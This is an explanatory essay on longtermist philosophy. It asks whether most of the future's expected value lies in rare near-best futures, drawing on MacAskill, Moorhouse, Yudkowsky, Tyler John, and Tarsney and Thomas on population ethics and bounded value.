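# Whether most expected future value lies in rare near-best futures

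## What does it mean to say that the value of the future is heavy-tailed?

Some philosophers who study humanity's long-term prospects argue that the value of the future is heavy-tailed. They mean that a few of the futures humanity could reach are so much better than the rest that they account for a large share of the average value. On this view, humanity could survive, grow rich and spread to other stars, and still achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have.

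Most people who discuss the idea are longtermists, who think that people today should care a great deal about how the far future goes, mainly because it could contain so many lives. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) roughly estimate that there could be around 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, around 10^36 if it settles the Milky Way, and 10^45 if minds can also run on computers. They use such estimates to argue for strong longtermism, the view that present actions matter most for their effects on the far future. More exactly, it holds that in the most important decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years or so.

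The argument works even if the huge scenarios are unlikely, because it uses expected value, which is the average of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the expected number, so how the remaining probability is divided among smaller scenarios hardly affects the total. The expected number of future lives therefore comes almost entirely from scenarios that may well never happen. The heavy-tail claim is that something similar is true of value.

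### Size and value

The number of lives or settled galaxies in a future measures its size but doesn't determine its value. Two civilisations could fill the same galaxies for the same length of time and differ a millionfold in value, if one used its energy to support excellent lives and the other spent all but a millionth of its energy on monuments that nobody visits.

In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment to the philosopher Toby Ord, MacAskill separates how long humanity's future lasts from how good it is. He treats the future's value as its average value over time multiplied by its duration, so one can improve it by making it last or by making it better while it lasts. He thinks duration is plausibly close to all-or-nothing, with humanity either dying out within the next thousand years or surviving for billions, while average value could fall anywhere between the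 best and the worst possible. So even if humanity survives for billions of years, the value of its future remains largely open.

### Giving a future a number

To say that one whole future is "ten times as good" as another, we need a way to measure the value of futures. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell, defines a scale using gambles. Extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and leaves no morally valuable successor, has value 0. A best feasible future, roughly the best that humanity could realistically hope for, has value 1. Any other future has value *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction. The gamble's expected value is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

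The essays' standard example is common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, and nature has recovered. Suppose that someone, after thinking it over, finds a guarantee of this future exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. On a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1, common-sense utopia is worth 0.3 to that person. A coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction has an expected value of 0.5, so the same person has to rate the coin toss above guaranteed common-sense utopia.

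The same goes for any figure below 0.5. On this scale, anyone who calls common-sense utopia "less than half as good" as the best feasible future must prefer a 50–50 gamble between that best future and extinction to the certainty of a hundred billion happy lives at a time. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this is not intuitively obvious. In *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay of the series, published by the research organisation Forethought, they accept that their view would have us hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over many guaranteed futures that seem truly wonderful.

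Intuition suggests the opposite, though how strongly depends on the odds considered. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on whether longtermists should care only about avoiding catastrophe, reports the common-sense judgement that no future could be good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Taken at face value, this judgement implies that common-sense utopia has more than 0.1% of the value of the best future. That is a weak constraint, since a future with only 1% of the best future's value would satisfy it.

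Rating a gamble as better also doesn't mean that anyone should take it. MacAskill distinguishes what one should hope for from what one may choose. A person could think the coin toss has the more valuable prospects and still think it very wrong to stake other people's lives on it. One's own refusal to toss the coin may therefore come from a rule against imposing risks, and be little evidence of how the futures compare in value.

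A future worse than extinction has a negative value, and one better than the benchmark has a value above 1. For example, if a gamble with a 20% chance of a best feasible future and an 80% chance of some miserable one is exactly as good as extinction, the miserable future is worth −0.25.

The method works only for moral views on which any two prospects can be compared and the rankings do not run in circles. However good or bad an outcome is, some shift in the odds must be able to make up for it. And adding the same chance of a third outcome to both sides of a comparison must not reverse the ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any ranking with these properties can be put into numbers of this kind. Plenty of moral views meet the conditions, including some on which producing good outcomes is only one part of morality. Other views don't allow every comparison. Someone might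 hold that neither a future of contemplative monks nor a future of explorers is better than the other, and that they are not equally good either, in which case some futures have no place on the scale. MacAskill calls the assumption that all prospects can be compared "very substantive", and the essays mostly set aside views that reject it.

### Three grades of future

A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so only about one possible outcome in ten thousand, weighted by probability, would be better. The probabilities are those that an imagined observer would assign if they knew far more than anyone does now but still could not predict chaotic events. MacAskill defines it this way to keep the benchmark fixed. If it depended on a reader's current beliefs, it would change whenever the reader learned something, and if it rose with every improvement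 in humanity's prospects, progress towards it would be hard to measure. Each moral view has its own best feasible future, because moral views rank outcomes differently.

A near-best future, which the essays also call a eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future. A mostly-great future has at least 50%. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as a rise from 45% to 55%.

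Because these are fractions, a marvellous world can still have a low score. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill describes Cockaigne, an imagined medieval land where everyone stays young and there is always enough to eat. A medieval peasant might well mistake a rich country today for Cockaigne, but the people living in that country know it is far from perfect. MacAskill suspects that what people now picture as utopia may likewise fall far short of what is possible.

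### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to contribute a large share of the total or the average. Wealth is an example. If ninety-nine people have $100,000 each and one person has $1 billion, their average wealth is about $10 million. The billionaire holds 99% of the total, and each of the others has about 1% of the average. Height does not have a heavy tail. Even a very tall person in a group of a hundred adults accounts for only a little over 1% of the total height, and the average is a good guide to a typical person's height. A power law is one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, in which doubling a threshold cuts the number of cases above it by the same factor, however high the threshold already is.

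Heavy-tailed distributions vary widely in how much of the total the top cases hold, so the label alone does not show how concentrated value is. Wealth, for example, roughly follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that bell curve is 1 (in natural logarithms), the top 1% of cases hold about 9% of the total. If it is 3, they hold about 75%. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even if the good done by different uses of resources is heavy-tailed, the best uses need not do far more good than the others, because that depends on the distribution's parameters, and physical limits presumably cut the tail off somewhere.

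Whether the value of the future is heavy-tailed also depends on which futures go into the distribution. The relevant futures are those likely to come about, in which people with aims of their own will be arranging matter. Nearly all the ways in which matter could be arranged are worthless, but it doesn't follow that nearly all likely futures are. The same paper points out that almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars quite reliably.

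### Three claims

Discussions of this subject often run together three claims.

- The shortfall claim: most futures in which humanity survives achieve a small fraction of attainable value.
- The concentration claim: most of the expected value of the future comes from rare near-best futures.
- The priority claim: improving the trajectory of the future therefore deserves priority over making sure that humanity survives.

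Most futures can fall far short of the best even if the best futures supply little of the expected value. Suppose that, given survival, one future in ten thousand is worth 1 and practically all the others are worth 0.05. The shortfall claim is true, because the typical future is far worse than the best. But the concentration claim is false, because the expected value is about 0.05 and the best futures supply only 0.2% of it. Now suppose instead that 95% of surviving futures are worth 0.001 and 5% are worth 1. The expected value is again about 0.05, but near-best futures now supply 98% of it, so the concentration claim is true. Knowing the average is therefore not enough to tell whether most of the expected value lies in near-best futures or in ordinary ones.

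Concentration does imply shortfall, at least in simple cases. If near-best futures make up 5% of the possibilities and still carry most of the expected value, the other 95% can be worth only about 0.05 on average, leaving aside futures worse than extinction and futures far above the benchmark. In these cases, evidence for concentration is also evidence for shortfall, but an argument that most futures fall short does not establish concentration.

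The priority claim also needs premises about what people can do. Working on a vast problem can still be a poor use of effort if nobody can change the outcome, or if any change soon disappears. MacAskill accepts the shortfall claim but puts work on improving the future only "in the same ballpark" as work on survival, mainly because he doubts how much such work can achieve. The heavy-tail idea can even support the opposite conclusion. If everything short of the best were nearly worthless, futures would fall into two groups, and one might think the whole task was to avoid the worthless group, as people who work on catastrophic risks already try to do.

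### How the question arose

That two-heap picture appears in earlier work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that for utilitarians who count all future lives equally, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". An existential risk is one that threatens to bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. Bostrom later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He recognised that the rule relies on the two-heap picture, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones.

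MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future* departed from that picture. In a figure that appears only in an endnote, quoted in Eli Lifland's review *My take on What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of civilisation's continuation at "less than 1 percent" of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. The endnote contrasts this with Ord, who gave humanity something like a fifty-fifty chance of getting close to the best possible future if it avoids major catastrophe over the next few centuries. If "close to the best" means near-best, and the remaining futures are on balance no worse than extinction, Ord's odds imply an expected value of at least 45 percent of the best, more than forty-five times MacAskill's figure. Lifland leaned towards Ord but tentatively put the chance at only about 15 percent.

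*Better Futures* followed in August 2025. MacAskill's illustrative figure for the value of the future given survival is less than 10%, and the essays explain in detail why it might be so low. In January 2026, *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) used the argument to criticize Bostrom's rule. It argues that Maxipok depends on the assumption that futures cluster at two extremes, and that decisions that fall well short of existential catastrophe, such as which values developers build into powerful AI or how the first global institutions are designed, could also permanently change the value of the future.

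## Why might a future that looks wonderful capture little of what was possible?

Common-sense utopia is a good test of the shortfall claim because so little seems wrong with it. Its hundred billion inhabitants are happy and free, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. This is at least a mostly-great future according to a view Moorhouse and MacAskill call easygoing liberalism. On that view, it matters that people live the lives they choose but not much which lives those are, so abundance and freedom are more or less enough.

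There are two main arguments that a future that looks wonderful could capture little of what was possible. One is that a single flaw, perhaps invisible to everyone living with it, could remove most of the future's value. The other is that some ways of using matter and energy produce vastly more value than others, so a civilisation that uses its resources for merely good things achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have.

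### Moral catastrophes, past and present

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and ranks fixed at birth. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these arrangements came from prevailing moral beliefs rather than scarcity, and that even the victims often didn't see them as wrong. They think people today are in a similar position. Their main example is animal farming, in which tens of billions of animals a year live in misery. They say this suffering may outweigh most or all of the improvement in human wellbeing.

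People who reject this example usually have one of their own. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, socialists see extreme inequality, and many religious believers see most of humanity following the wrong faith. Moorhouse and MacAskill call each of these a moral catastrophe by the standards of the view in question. They take the phrase from the philosopher Evan Williams but use it for a large loss of value, whether or not anybody has acted wrongly. Each view implies that the world has lost a significant part of its possible value, but need not imply that the world is worse than extinction.

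This history shows that terrible flaws can go unnoticed for centuries. It is weaker evidence about a rich future, because abundance might remove the flaws. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede this, and compare the world to someone with severe chronic pain whose life is bad now but would be close to ideal if doctors found a cure. The catastrophes alleged by people with rival moral views also can't all be real, since opponents and defenders of abortion can't both be right about what is going wrong. But their disagreement does suggest that most people today are not acting on the correct view, whichever it is.

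### What common-sense utopia could lack

The shortfall claim therefore depends mostly on flaws that wealth and freedom would not fix. The simplest is that a society could be too small. On the total view, which ranks populations by their sum of wellbeing, a galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a single solar system with a hundred billion of them. The people in that solar system need not feel this as a loss, because a bigger society wouldn't make any of them better off, and the people who could have lived elsewhere would never exist to object.

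A society with fixed resources still has to decide how many people to support. Suppose it could have either ten trillion people with a wellbeing of 10 each, or a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each. On the total view, the larger population is worth 100 trillion and the smaller one 10 trillion, so choosing the smaller one loses 90% of the value. Critical-level views count only the wellbeing above some positive threshold and subtract any shortfall below it. With the threshold at 12, the smaller population is worth 8.8 trillion and the larger one −20 trillion, which is worse than having nobody at all. Yet everyone in both populations is glad to be alive, and they couldn't learn from their own lives which view is right. Theory is unlikely to settle the question easily either, because philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every one of several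 principles that each look obvious.

The length of lives raises the same difficulty. A future society might run huge numbers of happy digital beings, each for a single task, and then shut them down. On a critical-level view, each of these short lives could fall below the critical level, in which case creating them would make the world worse. Another society might contain a few immensely long lives. If each extra century adds less to a life than the one before, then on the total view that society would have done better to share the same years among more people.

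In a common-sense utopia, digital beings suffer little, but humans might still own them. Owned beings could be far worse off than they might have been, even if they never suffer. Deleting or heavily altering them would cause death on an enormous scale, which matters if death is bad in itself. On some views, owning a being with moral status is wrong even when it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. Owners might not notice any problem, because their software would seem content. Giving digital beings full rights has risks too. If they can vote and they multiply faster than humans, they would soon hold most of the political power, and someone who thinks human values are special might regard that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

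People could also act on the wrong theory of wellbeing. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, and preference theorists think that getting what one wants is what matters. These theories support similar choices today, since money, health and education help people on all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this agreement may be an artefact of how philosophers test theories. Philosophers keep a theory only if it fits people's intuitions about familiar cases, so the remaining theories agree on those cases but could diverge widely on unfamiliar ones.

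A civilisation that can design minds would no longer be limited to familiar kinds of lives. It might build "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. On an objective-list theory, filling the future with them would lose nearly everything of value, though the machines would be unlikely to object. Or people might lead rich lives full of achievement and friendship. If hedonism is true, they would be wasting resources that could have supported far more bliss, but they would have no reason to be discontented.

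A future that looks wonderful could also have allocated the resources of space badly. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that during the first periods of space settlement, humanity will claim essentially all the resources it will ever reach, so a bad allocation could be permanent. If resources go to whoever arrives first, a tiny group may end up with nearly everything. Equal shares might leave large parts of the universe with people who have no use for them, especially if trade is limited. Some environmentalists would want to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature preserve, but someone who prefers a planet of flourishing lives to a barren rock would see that as losing most of the possible value. People on Earth could live equally well in every one of these cases, so they might never think to reconsider the allocation.

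A lack of diversity would be just as hard to notice. Engineers might discover the best possible life and copy it a trillion times. If variety matters in itself, the copies after the first would add little, and almost all the value the resources could have produced would be lost. But each copy would still have an excellent life and couldn't tell from the inside that it was one of a trillion, and someone who simply added up wellbeing would find nothing missing.

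Moorhouse and MacAskill list many further mistakes. Future people might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, much as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs. They might allow some suffering for the sake of autonomy when suffering should count for far more, or lock in their values before thinking them through. They might also value their own time too highly. Suppose a society in 2100 gives each successive year 2% less weight than the one before, and it can make 2101 better by one unit at the cost of making every year from 2300 onwards half a unit worse, for a million years. By its own reckoning the later losses come to about 0.44 units, so it accepts. Without the discounting, it has given up about half a million units for one. (In the essay's own version the losses begin in 2250. At 2% a year they would then add up to about 1.2 units, and even the discounting society would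 refuse.)

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on most of these questions, there is often no option that would guarantee a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. They suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors, so that one very low factor is enough to lose most of the value.

The length of the list overstates the case, though, because nobody holds all of the moral views it draws on, and on any single view only some of the items would cause a large loss of value. For a hedonist who adds up pleasure, creating the wrong kinds of mind could lose almost all of the future's possible value, but making those minds all alike would lose none.

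A future can also have a real flaw and still keep most of its value. Many egalitarians would not say that inequality removes more than half of common-sense utopia's value, as the gamble scale defines "half". Small scale is the strongest candidate for a flaw that does remove that much, but only for people who already think that value keeps growing with population. So even with the argument from single flaws, the shortfall claim depends largely on which moral view is correct.

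### Yudkowsky's fragility thesis

The idea that one missing ingredient could ruin a future is older than the *Better Futures* essays. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, claimed that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He doesn't think the future has to look familiar, and would count one in which strange beings trade unimaginable goods for incomprehensible purposes as a success.

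Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A powerful mind might have nearly all human values but no desire to avoid repetition, so it might find one superb experience and replay it forever. Another mind might seek the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so that it feels it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He adds that losing some human values, though not every one, would be enough on its own to destroy the future's value.

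Yudkowsky argues that not every intelligent mind would find endless repetition pointless, because the human kind of boredom is an accident of evolution. A mind pursuing some other goal would explore for a while, settle on the best option it had found, and then repeat it for the rest of its existence. It would seek novelty only to find something better.

The essay mostly states this conclusion and relies on Yudkowsky's earlier writing to defend it. Its examples all involve minds that lack some basic human value and pursue the remaining ones to the limit, whereas the inhabitants of common-sense utopia get bored, care about real friends and are conscious. Moorhouse and MacAskill need the further claim that people with ordinary human values could also lose most of what was possible. The boredom example supports them to the extent that it shows how much can depend on a single value, but it doesn't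 show that human societies are likely to be missing one.

### Is the nearness of utopia an illusion?

Many people still feel that common-sense utopia must be most of the way to the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a psychological explanation. People tend to think that life would be almost perfect if only they had some particular thing, but once they get it, they reset their expectations and want more. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill. A society that reached common-sense utopia might likewise get used to it and notice how much better things could be.

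This explanation is not decisive. A person who is dissatisfied after getting everything they wanted may have discovered a real shortfall or may have become hard to please, and the treadmill is consistent with both. Psychologists also dispute how strong the effect is. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the comparison could also mislead by suggesting that people will always notice what is missing. They worry most about flaws that leave everyone content. Future people could even engineer themselves and their descendants to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

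The feeling that utopia is close can also count as evidence. Philosophers judge moral theories partly by how well they fit firm convictions about particular cases, and the conviction that common-sense utopia is an enormous success is among the firmest. It is least trustworthy on questions of scale. In surveys, the amount people say they would pay for a charitable project often hardly varies with how much good the project would do, so intuition probably doesn't register the difference between one inhabited solar system and a billion. There is less reason to distrust it on autonomy, friendship or variety. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves stress that judgements about the far future are especially open to bias, and that warning applies equally to the judgement that small flaws are ruinous and the judgement that they aren't.

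### Power laws of value

The boldest version of the argument from unequal uses of resources is in "Power Laws of Value", an essay by the philosopher Tyler John. John considers the possibility that strange things matter a great deal and hardly anybody cares about them. According to his Moral Power Laws hypothesis, moral value follows a power law across all the states of the world that humans like for their own sake and want to promote and preserve, with each state weighted by how strongly humans want it. John pictures a graph that orders these states from least to most valuable and gives more width to those that people want more strongly. The line stays near the bottom for almost the whole width and rises sharply at the end.

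To make this plausible, John begins with 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain. They could make up one human, 430 rats or, by John's count, 86 billion nematode worms. (The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so the true number is nearer 285 million.) People disagree about which of these would be best, but John thinks one is probably vastly more valuable than the other two. A thousand times as many neurons would allow more options, including a single giant mind. John argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if human brains were exactly the best way to turn neurons into value.

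For someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, the best arrangement might be hedonium, which is matter organised to yield as much pleasure as possible. According to a forum encyclopedia entry, *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay. A passage quoted under the same title on Pablo Stafforini's website describes how an AI with pleasure as its only goal might produce hedonium by building very efficient computers, running euphoric digital minds on them, and removing every mental faculty that the euphoria didn't require, perhaps keeping little more than the reward circuits.

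John cites Bostrom's estimate that computers at the physical limit could use matter about 10^20 (a hundred billion billion) times as efficiently as brains do. Removing whatever pleasure doesn't need would add at least a few more factors of ten. Since few people want a universe full of hedonium, John suggests that humanity might capture as little as 10^−20 of attainable value. The essay doesn't derive this figure, but it follows if people fill the universe with biological brains, the best use of the same matter was computation, and value rises in proportion to the amount of computation.

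The last two suppositions will appeal mainly to hedonists who think minds can run on computers. John's own expectations count against the first. John guessed in a reply to comments on the essay that about 75% of everything will be computers, because they are so much more useful than organisms. Converting the rest would then raise the value of the future by only a third, which eliminates nearly all of the factor of 10^20. Any huge shortfall that remains must come from what the computers are doing. They might be running minds that nobody would call the best, or they might not be conscious at all, a possibility John finds scarier than people's attachment to biology.

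A future with only, say, 10^−5 of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow, as Moorhouse pointed out in a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*.

John also gives examples for people who aren't hedonists. Someone who values diversity for its own sake might think that a thousand identical spheres are worth a thousandth as much as a thousand spheres that each differ by one electron. And if consciousness has a sharp boundary, a tiny physical change could separate a mind that matters from an object that doesn't. The first example is hard to take seriously, since most people who value diversity care about larger differences than one electron. A commenter objected to the second that a sharp boundary doesn't make the best states rare or far better than the others. Everything on the conscious side of the boundary might be about equally good.

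Commenters also asked why value should follow a power law rather than some other heavy-tailed distribution. John conceded that the essay gave no argument for a power law and didn't depend on one, though John does have power-law intuitions about how pleasure grows as matter is optimised for it. The essay therefore supports the claim that some things people might make are many orders of magnitude better than others. It doesn't establish what share of the total value the best things would hold, so the figure of 10^−20 is still an illustration.

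Antirealists, who think there are no moral facts independent of what people value, might object that hedonium can't be worth more than people take it to be worth. John replies that people disagree with each other and can learn more about what they themselves care about. A better antirealist objection, which John calls a good one, is that human values may not be definite enough. Evolution and life on Earth have given people feelings about children, forests and music, but perhaps nothing that settles, even after all possible reflection, whether a star's energy should go to one godlike mind or to 10^40 flickers of pleasure.

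John answers partly from experience. After thinking about insects, John came to believe that all insect life together is intrinsically more valuable than the whole human species, but can't say whether this was a discovery about John's own values or a kind of self-deception. If the antirealist is right, then where people's values don't rank two futures, neither future can be given a number. The claim that common-sense utopia falls far short of what was possible is then neither true nor false, so antirealism doesn't show that common-sense utopia does well.

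### How unequal are human experiences?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the quality of experience has a heavy tail, as wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers do. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote of love that he would often have given up "all the rest of life for a few hours of this joy", and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic episodes. Taken literally, and if "a few" means five, Dostoevsky's remark makes each second of bliss worth more than 60 million ordinary seconds. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade, but they treat the remarks as signs that the experiences were extreme.

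Forethought's essay also mentions a survey in which more than half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) describes such a survey, run in 2019 as a pilot for a larger study. The researchers wanted to know whether the strongest human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, and paid them $1.75 each. Respondents named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, rated them from 0 to 10, and then said how many times more intense the top one was than the second.

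Of 110 survey responses, 13 looked like the work of bots or people who weren't trying. Removing these and any unclear or inconsistent answers left 77 answers each for pleasure and pain. The median ratio was 2 for both. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reason that if intensity doubles at each step from the mildest experience to the most intense, six or seven steps are enough to reach a factor of a hundred. They also simulated people remembering 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences drawn from either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution, and the lognormal version matched the survey answers better.

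This result depends mostly on the assumption about steps, because respondents never compared their strongest experiences with mild ones. Fitting the data better than a bell curve is also an easy test to pass, and it doesn't support a power law over other heavy-tailed distributions. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that respondents may have exaggerated or struggled with ratios, and about one in six of the 77 gave their second most intense experience a higher score than their most intense one. In a forum discussion of *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, a commenter called Falk suggested giving everyone the same reference point. Each person would rest a palm on a desk under a jug holding three gallons of water, call that pain 20, and rate past pains against it with no upper limit.

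If the survey is nevertheless right, a hedonist could say that some uses of a human brain are a hundred times better than others, since a brain in ecstasy presumably needs about as much energy as a bored one. Bostrom's figure is still 10^18 times larger than that. Moorhouse and MacAskill account for the remaining difference by pointing out that Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and that nobody knows what larger or more interconnected minds could feel.

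They add that uncertainty helps their case, because anyone unsure whether value per unit of resources is heavy-tailed should have heavy-tailed expectations. This is true of averages. Someone who gives a 10% chance that the best use of resources is a million times better than a typical one, and a 90% chance that it is only twice as good, should expect it to be about 100,000 times better on average. But that person also thinks it 90% likely that a typical use achieves half of the value that was possible.

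## Which moral views make the best futures a narrow target?

How far common-sense utopia falls short depends on the moral view used to judge it. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore call a view fussy if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and easygoing if many do. To test a view, they consider how the future is likely to go if humanity survives and people put no more effort than they do today into pursuing the best outcomes because they are best. The view is fussy if, under those conditions, the probability of a mostly-great future (one worth at least 0.5) is below about 1%.

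The condition about effort separates the size of the target from whether anyone will aim at it. Someone with a fussy view can still be optimistic if they expect future people to work out what is best and pursue it. Whether a view is fussy depends on facts as well as values. For example, a view on which only happiness and freedom matter is easygoing if rich societies usually end up happy and free, but fussy if they usually end up as dictatorships.

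### Views with no upper limit

On a linear view, attainable value grows in proportion to the resources used well, without an upper limit. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. At large scales, linear views are separable, meaning that the value each region of space and time adds doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere.

Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. If an ideal society filled the Milky Way and nobody put the other galaxies to good use, that future would have one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. Using more galaxies isn't enough, because the fraction of value achieved is the share of resources used multiplied by how well people use them, compared with the best possible use. A civilisation that used 70% of the reachable universe 70% as well as possible would achieve 49% of the possible value, just short of a mostly great future.

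Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that almost all resources must go to almost exactly the best use. This slightly overstates the requirement, since using half the resources perfectly would be enough. It also relies on their belief that the best uses produce far more value than typical ones. If typical uses were 60% as good as the best, a civilisation that settled nine-tenths of the reachable universe would achieve 54% of the best possible value without aiming at anything in particular. *Beyond Existential Risk* is agnostic about whether the best uses are over a thousand times better than nearly all the other likely ones. But a linear view is fussy even if the gap is much smaller, as long as typical uses are less than half as good as the best.

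A total utilitarian might also have aims with diminishing returns. They might try to maximise the chance of creating infinite value, starting with the most promising methods. Or they might attempt acausal trade, in which civilisations too far apart to communicate each do something the other values because each predicts the other will do the same. In both cases the first resources used would matter most, so a small part of the universe could achieve most of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people would still have to devote those resources to something very specific and unusual, so the view would remain fussy.

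Value need not grow in proportion to resources. If it grew faster than resources, it would be worth accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find very implausible. They also set aside views on which value grows without limit but ever more slowly, because they think these combine the problems of linear and bounded views. That dismissal is too quick, because some of these views are easygoing about scale. Suppose the value humanity adds grows with the logarithm of the number of stars it uses ideally. There are about 10^22 reachable stars, and the logarithm of 10^11 is half that of 10^22. An ideal society using 10^11 stars, roughly the number in the Milky Way, would then achieve half the value of one using every reachable star, which would make it mostly great.

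The main reason to doubt linear views is that they rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If common-sense utopia occupies one star system out of 10^22, it has at most about 10^−22 of the best feasible value on a linear view. The gamble's expected value is about 10^−5 on the same scale, some 10^17 times higher. Philosophers call this kind of ranking fanaticism, and one way to avoid it is to put a limit on value.

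### Limits on the value of the whole universe

On a bounded view, value can't exceed some fixed limit, and it rises more and more slowly as it approaches that limit. Such a view could favour common-sense utopia, since a fairly small amount of good could already achieve most of the possible value, but this depends on what the limit applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural choice is the value of everything that ever exists, including past animals and any aliens. Humanity then makes a small addition to a huge total, and over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to the good that humanity adds.

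For example, let the value of the universe be *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the amount of good in it, and suppose that humanity could add up to 100 units. In an otherwise empty universe, adding 1 unit raises the value from 0 to 0.5, and adding 100 raises it to 0.99, so one unit achieves just over half of the possible increase. If the rest of the universe already contains a million units, both increases are tiny, and the first is about 1% of the second, as it would be on a linear view. With a background of only 100 units, adding 50 would achieve 67% of the possible increase, compared with 50% on a linear view. How closely the view resembles a linear one therefore depends on how much good exists elsewhere compared with the most that humanity could add.

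*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) proves that many non-additive views behave similarly. On these views, the value of a world is not simply the sum of separate contributions from each individual. The simplest case is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average wellbeing. Suppose that *Z* individuals with an average wellbeing of *c* exist whatever anyone does. Adding *n* people with an average of *x* changes the overall average by *n*(*x* − *c*)/(*Z* + *n*). If *Z* is far larger than *n*, the denominator hardly changes, so the effect is nearly proportional to *n*(*x* − *c*), which is the formula for a critical-level view with threshold *c*.

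In an empty world, an average utilitarian would rather create 10 people with a wellbeing of 50 than 100 people with a wellbeing of 10. If a million people with a wellbeing of 0 already exist, the average utilitarian would rather create the 100, because they raise the average about twice as much as the 10 would.

Tarsney and Thomas proved that views on which each extra life adds less value than the last become additive when the background population is large enough. Many egalitarian views do too, though they still give extra weight to people who are badly off.

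One exception is geometric rank discounting, which gives the worst-off person the most weight, the next worst-off a fixed fraction of that, and so on up the ranking. Suppose each weight is 90% of the one before and 86 people already have a wellbeing of 100. Then it is better to add two people at 99 than one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks so high that their wellbeing gets almost no weight. Adding any number of excellent lives can also make the world worse simply because enough slightly better lives already exist, an implication that Tarsney and Thomas call crazy.

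Their estimates of the background population are deliberately low. About 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and about 5 × 10^20 vertebrates in the last 500 million years. Counting only the mammals, and scaling each down for its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, still gives the equivalent of about 2.3 × 10^13 humans, thousands of times the present human population.

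These numbers may be large enough to matter for many present choices, but they are too small to make the views fussy about scale. That would require a background population that is large compared with everyone humanity could ever create, for which Tarsney and Thomas quote Bostrom's estimate of at least 10^32 century-long lives. On the averaging formula, adding people at a given level of wellbeing achieves half of the greatest possible gain once *n* equals *Z*. If the background were only Earth's past vertebrates, that would take 5 × 10^20 new lives, one 200-billionth of 10^32.

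Whether these views are fussy about scale therefore depends on whether the universe contains many other civilisations. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part anyone can observe, and possibly infinite. It would then very likely contain a vast number of other civilisations. That is a reasonable guess, but the question remains open.

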